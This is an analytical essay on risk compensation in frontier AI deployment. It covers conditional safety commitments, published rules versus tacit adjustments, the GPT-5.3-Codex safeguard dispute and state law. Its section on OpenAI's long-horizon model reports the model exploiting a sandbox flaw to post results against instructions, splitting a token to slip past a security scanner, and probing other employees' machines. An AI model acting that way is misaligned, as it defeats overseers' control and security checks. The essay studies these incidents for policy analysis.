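Trammell acknowledges that the sudden change at the limit is unrealistic. A company close to its limit would still respond to better safety, but only a little, just as airlines might fly slightly more if planes became safer.

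### Whether caution is holding developers back

The result therefore depends on how far C is below the level the company would choose if safety were no concern. When caution keeps C far below that level, the company has a lot of unused capability to deploy once the danger falls. Almost all the benefit of safety work remains if the company is already deploying nearly everything it wants to, because it has little left to add.

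Trammell thinks this helps explain why compensation seems stronger in NASCAR than on ordinary roads. A little more speed can greatly improve a racing driver's chance of winning, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes. Heroin is a more extreme case. Most people avoid it because they fear its dangers. Trammell suggests that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, so many people might eventually use it that it would cause more deaths than alcohol does.

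He concludes that compensation should typically more than offset the safety gain if the developer prefers life without the technology to a catastrophe and if caution is keeping deployment far below what it would otherwise be. He expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, mainly because caution often isn't holding deployment back that much. People also take time to respond, and safety work reduces the danger in the meantime.

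An exchange in the comments under Trammell's post focused on whether the condition about caution holds in AI. One commenter called the condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it applied, saying that developers were not holding back much for safety and might never do so. If they are going at full speed anyway, safety work cannot speed them up and is simply good.

The commenter did think it realistic that developers might one day hold back, and that earlier safety work would make them hold back less. Even then, the greatest danger might come from the least worried developer pressing ahead. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which would make such an outlier less likely. On this argument, safety research could reduce the total risk even where compensation is strongest.

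Trammell largely accepted the point about restraint. He edited his introduction to say that he did not know how large the effect was in AI, and that nothing in his post was specific enough to settle the question. He guessed that developers were not holding back much, but that there was a good chance this would change. If a system could bring enormous benefits but also carried a large risk, a developer might deploy far less than it would if the system were safe.

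He accepted that work that mainly informs people about risk differs from work that makes a system safer. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, for example, may persuade a developer to deploy less. He also suggested requiring more safety work while capping capability. A rule that permits deployment once safeguards are in place does not do both.

When Trammell wrote, the most advanced AI systems could be described as neither very capable nor very dangerous, but that description does not fit GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has limited the model's most advanced cyber functions, which suggests that, at least in cybersecurity, the company held back out of caution something it could otherwise have deployed. Better safeguards could therefore lead to wider access.

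No one yet knows how strongly developers respond to such improvements. Trammell had seen no estimate for AI or other catastrophic risks, and delays in developers' responses would make one difficult to produce. If companies' releases haven't changed a month after a safety method is published, that is only weak evidence that the method had no effect, because a company may take much longer to build and launch the product that the method made acceptable.

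## Whether conditional commitments are risk compensation by design

In Trammell's model, a developer deploys more when other people make AI safer, without following a rule to do so. A company with a conditional commitment sets a rule in advance that allows it, once the safeguards exist, to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic hoped that this would act as a forcing function, but it also looks like planned risk compensation.

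The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Without the safeguards, the developer would withhold the model.
2. With the safeguards, it releases the model.
3. Release exposes people to risks that they would not face if the developer withheld the model.
4. Therefore the developer spends part of the gain in safety on deployment.

### Whether the developer would have withheld the model

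The best evidence comes from Mythos, a class of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Anthropic first previewed these models, it made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards. The company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). On June 9, 2026, with new guardrails in place, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model called Fable 5 to everyone.

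This is stronger evidence than the release of Claude Opus 4, because further testing might have shown that Opus 4 didn't need the ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic seems to have set the condition for Mythos case by case. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyberattacks only as a capability to keep assessing, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them. Mythos therefore shows that a developer will hold back a model it considers dangerous, but not that a written commitment made it do so.

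The wording of the commitments gives some reason to doubt that developers would wait. Under version 2.2, which applied to Opus 4, Anthropic could respond to late safeguards with interim measures that were faster or simpler to implement, such as blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular domain or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. It would withdraw the model only if such measures failed, which it said "should rarely be necessary." A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* called the company's presentation of its policy misleading, arguing that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards.

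Part of this objection has a good answer. The interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard, so the premise holds if "the safeguards" includes substitutes that work equally well. However, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided whether a substitute was good enough, and the reader's doubt about what the company would do is harder to answer. The premise is well supported for Mythos, plausible for GPT-6 Astra and unproven for Opus 4.

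### Whether the safeguards lead to release

A developer that releases a model once safeguards are in place usually has other reasons to release it, such as revenue or competition. One could therefore object that these reasons, rather than the safeguards, caused the release.

Riskier behavior can be risk compensation even if a safety improvement is not its only cause. A driver who speeds up after getting better brakes already wanted to arrive sooner, and the brakes removed a reason to go slowly. Similarly, Anthropic presumably wanted to sell access to a Mythos-class model from the start, and the guardrails removed its stated reason for waiting.

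The permission can also extend to other models. Under version 2.2, meeting the ASL-3 requirements allowed Anthropic to train and deploy further models above the threshold. The security standard alone was enough for continued training, so good protection against theft could lead to more capable models before the protection against misuse was ready.

### Whether release adds exposure

Fable 5 users do not get the full abilities of Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that certain requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, go to Opus 4.8 instead. If this rerouting always worked, the release would give the public little new access to the dangerous abilities.

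Some risk would remain, because people look for ways around guardrails and the guardrails cover only some dangers. A successful jailbreak could do damage quickly. In testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic also released the same model as a new version of Mythos, without some of the safeguards, and is working on a program to give more vetted users access to it.

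A more serious difficulty is that a withheld model can still cause harm. Anthropic's current policy treats AI systems used inside AI companies as a possible source of catastrophe, since they might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce this risk if employees keep using it. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for misuse by the public than for sabotage by the model.

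### A ceiling on risk

Trammell's model can illustrate what happens when a rule limits risk and a developer takes all the risk the rule permits. The figures are not estimates, because no developer's rule contains such a number and real risks may not follow his formula.

With S for safety work and C for deployed capability, as before, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−C/S). Suppose a rule allows release only while this chance is at most 1 percent:

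1 − exp(−C/S) ≤ 0.01.

Solving for C gives a limit of −ln(0.99) × S, or about 0.01 × S. The table compares a developer under this rule with the unconstrained developer from the earlier example, for which k = 1.

| S | C under the ceiling | Risk | C without a ceiling | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1% | 3 | 53% |

If S doubled and C stayed at 0.02, the risk would fall to 0.5 percent. But the rule would then permit twice as much capability, and a developer that used all of it would bring the risk back to 1 percent, which is full compensation. The unconstrained developer would more than offset the gain.

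Even if a developer under the ceiling compensates fully, people are still far safer than they would be with the unconstrained developer at either level of S. The offset measures how much of an improvement the developer uses up, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

A ceiling also depends on a good estimate of S. If the developer believes S is 4 when it is 2, it deploys C = 0.04 and reports a risk of 1 percent, but the true risk is about 2 percent. A company's safeguards can be weaker than it thinks, as when Anthropic's contractors used its models with the biology classifiers' blocking turned off.

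The offset depends on how the company writes the rule. If the ceiling fell from 1 to 0.75 percent when S doubled, the permitted capability would rise by about half and the public would keep half the safety gain. With a fixed cap on C, the public would keep the whole gain.

Anthropic's earlier safety levels instead applied one set of safeguards to every model between two thresholds. Suppose new safeguards raise S from 2 to 4 while C is 0.02. The first model released under them carries a risk of 0.5 percent. As later models approach C = 0.04 under the same safeguards, the risk rises back toward 1 percent, and the developer uses up the gain without weakening any safeguard. Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least annually, which gave it a chance to notice such a rise.

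Frequent releases can have a similar effect. If each of ten releases carries an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent, even though every release meets the ceiling. Anthropic's current Risk Reports are better suited to this problem than a check on each new model, because they cover all of the company's publicly deployed models and include an overall assessment of risk.

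### What would have happened otherwise

Whether strong safeguards raise or lower the total risk depends on what the developer would have done without them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing the model carries a 1 percent risk with weak safeguards and 0.1 percent with strong ones, while withholding it carries none. Let q be the probability that a developer with only the weak safeguards would withhold the model.

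Without the strong safeguards, the expected risk is (1 − q) × 1 percent. With them, the developer releases the model and the risk is 0.1 percent. The strong safeguards therefore raise the expected risk only if q is more than 90 percent.

| Chance that the developer would have withheld the model | Expected risk without strong safeguards | Risk with strong safeguards | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
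| 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,100% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% | Undefined |

The last column compares these results with what would happen if the safeguards improved but the chance of release stayed the same. At q = 50 percent, the expected risk would then fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. Because the safeguards make release certain, it falls only to 0.1 percent, so the higher chance of release offsets 0.05 of the 0.45-point reduction, or about 11 percent. When the developer would certainly have withheld the model, the offset is undefined because the expected risk was already zero, and all the risk in that row comes from the decision to release.

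Better safeguards raise the 90 percent threshold. If safeguards cut the risk of release a hundredfold, q would have to exceed 99 percent for them to do harm. If they only halved the risk, q would have to exceed just 50 percent. The most worrying case is therefore a weak safeguard that persuades a cautious developer to proceed.

In this example, the more faithfully a company keeps its promise to withhold unsafe models, the more likely it is that finishing the safeguards will raise the risk. If the company would have ignored its promise, better safeguards only lower the risk. A kept promise may still be safer than an empty one, because it may be the reason the company built strong safeguards at all. The commitment cuts the risk from 1 to 0.1 percent if the company would otherwise have released the model with weak safeguards, but the same release raises the risk from zero to 0.1 percent compared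 with a permanent ban.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave a reason to compare conditional commitments with no commitment rather than with stricter ones. He argued that AI companies were not delaying their products to complete rigorous analyses of them, so the likely alternative to rough, early commitments was to put off risk management until the risks were much clearer. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

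His description was reasonable for 2024 but fits the models of 2026 less well. Anthropic held Mythos back although its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so a company with no written commitment might also withhold a model that was alarming enough. The right comparison for judging a commitment is what the company would have done without it, but for judging a new safeguard at a company that already keeps its commitment, it is how long the company would have waited for that safeguard.

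### Delay

A developer without adequate safeguards may need only a few more months to build them. Suppose a model with strong safeguards would be in use for 20 months before a successor replaced it, and its 0.1 percent risk builds up evenly over that time. If the safeguards are five months late and the developer waits for them, people use the model for only 15 months and the risk is 0.075 percent. Having the safeguards on time therefore adds 0.025 percentage points of risk, a quarter of the 0.1 points it adds when the alternative is never releasing the model.

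Delay can also affect the danger from later models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a period of rapid progress that ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and a developer puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety. The danger rises with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level of capability.

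A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months there. If it spends twice as long at a level, the extra knowledge must cut the monthly risk by more than half to reduce the total risk at that level.

The catastrophe in this analysis is a major failure or loss of control during development, so the analysis applies best to commitments that slow training, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer gains no extra time for safety research if it withholds a finished model from customers but trains the next one at full speed.

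### A rival's release

Withholding a model also achieves less if a rival already offers a similar one with weak safeguards. Suppose the rival's model carries a 1 percent risk whether or not a developer releases its own. If the developer releases its model with strong safeguards, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, and less if the attackers who would defeat those safeguards could have used the rival's model anyway. The developer has still taken a risk it could have avoided, but the effect on the total is small.

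Anthropic used a broader version of this argument when it rewrote its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet occurred.

Whether Anthropic commits to a delay now depends partly on its competitors. For models that could automate AI research, it promises to delay if needed in two cases:

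- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, and its own protections are not yet as good as theirs.

If some competitors are careless, neither promise applies, although Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing. In the example, careless rivals lower q, the chance that Anthropic would withhold a model. Better safeguards at Anthropic are then more likely to reduce total risk, because the company might release the model even without them.

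This reasoning assumes that rivals act independently. If one company's launch leads another to release a poorly protected model sooner, the first company has also caused some of the risk from that model. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment and describe any benefits of going ahead. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements do not expressly include considering whether its own release would lead a rival to release sooner.

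### Which commitments count

Some releases under conditional commitments are risk compensation and others are not.

| What the developer does | Is it risk compensation? |
|---|---|
| Adds safeguards to a model that it would have released anyway | No |
| Withholds a model and releases it once the safeguards work | Yes, compared with continued withholding |
| Deploys more capability as safeguards improve, up to a fixed limit on risk | Yes, and the offset is full if it uses the whole allowance |
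| Releases ever more capable models under one set of safeguards | Yes, if the safeguards are what allow the more capable models |
| Improves safeguards under a fixed cap on capability and access | No |

Fable 5 belongs in the second row. The parts of Astra's release that OpenAI held back until it had stronger safeguards probably do too. Opus 4 could belong in the first or the second, depending on whether Anthropic would have cleared it for release without the ASL-3 safeguards.

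Adding safeguards in order to deploy a model is still risk compensation when the company planned it that way. A railway that fits better brakes so that it can run faster trains is taking more risk because of the brakes, and so is a driver who gets better brakes and speeds up without thinking about it. If a company would have held its model back had the safeguards failed, the release depended on them, even if the company always meant to release the model and built the safeguards for that purpose.

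Planning the exchange does give the company more control than the unthinking driver has. The company can estimate the extra exposure in advance, set a limit and let outsiders check the calculation. The exchange can therefore leave people much safer than they would have been without the commitment. But tests that compare the same model with and without safeguards will overstate the benefit if the safeguards also lead to wider release, just as crash tests can overstate the benefit of seat belts.

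## Written deployment rules and unstated adjustments

A developer can also take more risk without planning to as its models become safer. Its staff see fewer bad outputs, worry less and release the next model a little sooner or to a few more people. This is tacit risk compensation, which follows no stated rule or limit on risk. A developer with a published deployment rule also accepts more exposure when safeguards improve, but outsiders have a better chance of holding it to a limit.

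| | Published rule | Tacit compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer set the limit in advance? | Yes, although it can amend the rule | No, it goes ahead when the people in charge feel comfortable |
| Can outsiders see the limit? | Yes | No, though the developer may explain its decision later |
| Can anyone check compliance? | Partly, by comparing the rule with what the developer did | No, because there is no rule to compare |
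| Can anyone enforce the limit? | Critics can embarrass the developer, and some governments can fine it | No, unless the developer breaks some other law |

Setting the limit early matters because the people who write it don't yet have a finished model and a launch date. Vague wording reduces that advantage because the developer can wait until launch day to decide what the limit means.

### Evidence of tacit compensation

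Trammell gave training on human feedback as a possible example of risk compensation in AI. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, which makes the model more reliable. Trammell suggested that this technique may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have. He distinguished this change in willingness to release from the possibility that the technique helped companies build more capable models, which would not count as risk compensation.

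The conjecture is plausible, but Trammell offered no evidence for it, and evidence would be hard to get. Training on human feedback also made models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to release them whether or not they thought the models were safer. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would need something like minutes of a meeting in which executives agreed to a release because the model now behaved better.

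A small change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, illustrates the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company launched the cloud version with no network access, partly to protect it from prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file hijacks the model. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI now lets them turn on internet access for each project and limit it to certain sites. The change is an unstated adjustment because OpenAI loosened a restriction without citing any limit on risk. But it is only weak evidence of compensation, because the reason OpenAI gave was user demand, not an improvement in safety.

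### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company gave its own staff limited access to it and monitored what the model did.

Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that contains an agent's actions, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission,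 but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, which kept the whole token from the scanner. It said openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

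OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of such incidents. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

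To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines in its user's area without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

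OpenAI cited no published rule for either the pause or the return. Its Preparedness Framework comes close to covering the case. It applies to significant agents used only internally, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when a model rated High in cybersecurity is in "large-scale internal deployment", but access to the long-horizon model was limited. OpenAI also lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as a capability it is still researching. If a model has this capability and is High in a tracked category, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards only as a "potential response".

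Most of the framework's triggers are capabilities, but OpenAI paused this model because of its behavior. A developer could know exactly how capable a model is and still have no published rule for what to do if the model keeps breaking out of its sandbox.

Restoring access was therefore a mild case of tacit risk compensation. OpenAI gave its staff access to the withdrawn model again because the safeguards had improved, but it stated no limit on the remaining risk. This was riskier than continuing the pause, but probably less risky than the period before the pause, when staff used the model without the new monitor. Outsiders cannot tell what test result would have kept the model offline. The monitor also leaves the last decision to a user who presumably wants the task finished.

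Discretion had an advantage here. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behavior, so a rule that depended on them would have let the model continue, but people noticed the problem during a limited trial and stopped it. OpenAI correctly concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. But a company can also write a rule for unexpected behavior. It could promise to suspend access after any escape from a sandbox, and to restore it only when the new safeguards catch a stated share of the replayed failures.

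### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied that rating as a precaution. This was the company's first High rating in that category.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that this rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation five days after the release.

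The argument is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column of safeguards for a High cyber model, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It mentions autonomy only in the neighboring column, which describes the risk. There, OpenAI warns that a model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other danger.

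OpenAI had already addressed the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process and that the company was confident it had complied with California's law.

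Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. Gallagher's article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, restates the Midas Project's case.

The critics' reading of the row is better, because the High rating triggers the safeguards and the risk column explains why they matter. But the framework as a whole was less clear, and the ambiguity predated the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written when this version was new, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. The reviewer had noticed the separate entry on long-range autonomy, and also that OpenAI might accept a model's lack of autonomy as evidence of safety.

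A more serious weakness in OpenAI's reply is that, even on the company's own reading, the safeguards depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for this, and relied on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It left the safeguards out because it was uncertain about autonomy, even though uncertainty about cybersecurity had led it to apply them.

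Some of the evidence in the system card pointed toward autonomy. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

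Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm, as OpenAI's partly did. But Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage and had given it short tasks, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could run a long campaign unnoticed. Apollo also found that the model seldom deceived people on its own initiative.

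OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time. The company conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the critics are right about the rule, OpenAI had not met it.

The dispute revived in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the attack to the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models had reportedly worked by themselves for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

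Calvin thought the unreleased model also appeared to meet the definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Johnston read the definition the same way but saw room for dispute. One of its two conditions refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough to count. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

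Because OpenAI had published its framework, critics could compare it with the system card and name the missing safeguard within days. But OpenAI had not said when access to the long-horizon model should return after the pause, so nobody could accuse it of restoring access too early.

### Gaps and targets

Written rules can fail even when their wording is precise. Gallagher writes that in August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

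xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls just below the limit only if it is the rate of lying.) The score may have landed there by chance. But once a company has a pass mark, it has a reason to keep adjusting a model until it passes and then stop.

A company can do this without cheating. Suppose a model lies 52 percent of the time, the limit is 50 percent and the test has 1,000 questions. Random variation gives the model about a 10 percent chance of scoring 50 or lower. If the company tests ten slightly different versions, all equally dishonest, the chance that at least one passes is about 66 percent, assuming that the results are independent. The company can then release a version that meets the limit and is no more honest than the others. (The figures are invented.)

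Developers can also dispute what counts as a new model. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety tests.

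A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is not certain, but the argument about model names is irrelevant because Google's promise referred to performance, and a score that more than doubles is a material increase.

Companies can therefore aim just inside a precise limit or argue about what a vague one means. A rule that puts a heavy burden on companies that admit a model is dangerous also gives them a reason not to admit it. These are good reasons to revise rules often and to use several tests, some of them secret until the model is finished, but they are weaker reasons to have no rule. Without its 50 percent limit, xAI could have released the same model at 71.9 percent, and nobody could have pointed out that it had broken a commitment.

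### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes the same basic duty to publish and follow a framework.

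Neither duty requires a model to reach a particular level of safety, so whether a company must withhold a model depends on what it wrote in its framework. If the framework forbids release without certain safeguards, releasing a model without them violates the framework and therefore the law. If the framework only describes how the company will consider risk, the company can release the model after considering the risk in that way.

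The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a duty to withhold a model. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the most serious risks are acceptable, but the company writes its own criteria for that decision.

| Law or code | Basic duty | Must a company withhold a model that fails its own standard? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | If its framework says so |
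| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | If its framework says so |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, adopt a framework and follow it | Yes, until the company judges the risk acceptable |

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks could become a legal duty in California. That duty would be hard to enforce because OpenAI's own leadership decides when the risks are low enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the internal group that advises them. A prosecutor would have an easier case if OpenAI had skipped a specific safeguard, as the Midas Project alleged it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

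Johnston called that alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, and be honest about it, and it may change the plan as needed. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the launch to match what it now says it meant. Because it did not, critics could hold it to the old text. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

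A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On that account, Anthropic is legally bound only to vague promises, while its most detailed ones are voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework builds on its Preparedness Framework, so a court might have to decide how far the law binds OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework itself.

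SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. In early 2026, Anthropic was reportedly approaching revenue of $20 billion a year, a rate that would bring in $1 million in less than half an hour. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might do more damage than the fine. GovAI similarly argued that breaking Anthropic's old promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators.

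Other provisions of SB 53 help outsiders find out what happened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower protection could matter more than the fines, because employees may be the only people who know that a safeguard was missing.

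California nearly adopted a stricter approach in 2024, when the legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

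### Outside audits

Under these laws, a company still does most of the checking itself. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company ignored this promise and then weakened it, so that outside review now happens only if OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it. It also calls the new wording more honest.

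Anthropic has gone somewhat further. GovAI reports that a third party reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, and that staff can report possible violations anonymously. Many employees can also read its unredacted Risk Reports. But a procedural review can confirm that Anthropic wrote a report on time without testing whether the report's conclusion is right. Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations exist to do broader reviews. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organizations would help create them by assuring them of a customer.

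The value of an audit also depends on the standard it applies. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. She prefers the arrangement for company accounts in the United States, where a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit, and companies cannot write the rules that auditors apply to them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which governments decide what outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

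The policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but does not think the companies should either.

Ball's argument is strongest for technical standards, such as how to test for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had not worked out. It is weaker when a company has already written a rule and people disagree about what it means. An outside body with the authority to interpret OpenAI's framework could have decided whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards before deployment, without writing any new standards.

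## Whether the commitments brought safeguards forward

The idea of a forcing function depends on the claim that a company will finish certain safeguards sooner if it may not launch its next model without them. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer had a required safeguard on launch day, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer would have built it later, or never, without the rule.

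A launch with the safeguards in place does not prove the claim. Suppose the safeguards are three months behind schedule as a launch approaches. The company can still comply with its rule in any of four ways:

- It can put more people on the safeguards and finish them sooner.
- It can launch later.
- It can lower the standard that the safeguards have to meet.
- It can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

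Safeguards are ready earlier only if developers work on them faster. Delaying the launch also protects the public, but lowering the standard or relying on a convenient test result leaves people with less protection than the rule seemed to require.

### The developers' testimony

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own policy and judged that it had worked as a forcing function. Anthropic wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", citing the classifiers it had built to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. It was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself and at reasonable cost. The review is more credible because Anthropic also admitted failures. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was too unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds to make a strong case.

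In an earlier statement, for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic reported that several teams, including security and red teaming, had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures in time. It also advised other companies to make sure staff expect missed safety deadlines to delay training and products. Hiring costs money, so it is better evidence than a statement of good intentions. But the policy was then only about six weeks old, and a fast-growing company might have hired many of these people anyway.

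Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, has given the fullest account. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks in biology and chemistry without this policy or one very like it. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.

In Karnofsky's account, much of the difficulty was getting busy people across the company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies ran the same protections. Some of these people had other priorities or doubted the danger. A public goal with the leadership's support gave everyone a reason to help, and he thinks this mattered more than the threat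 of a delayed launch.

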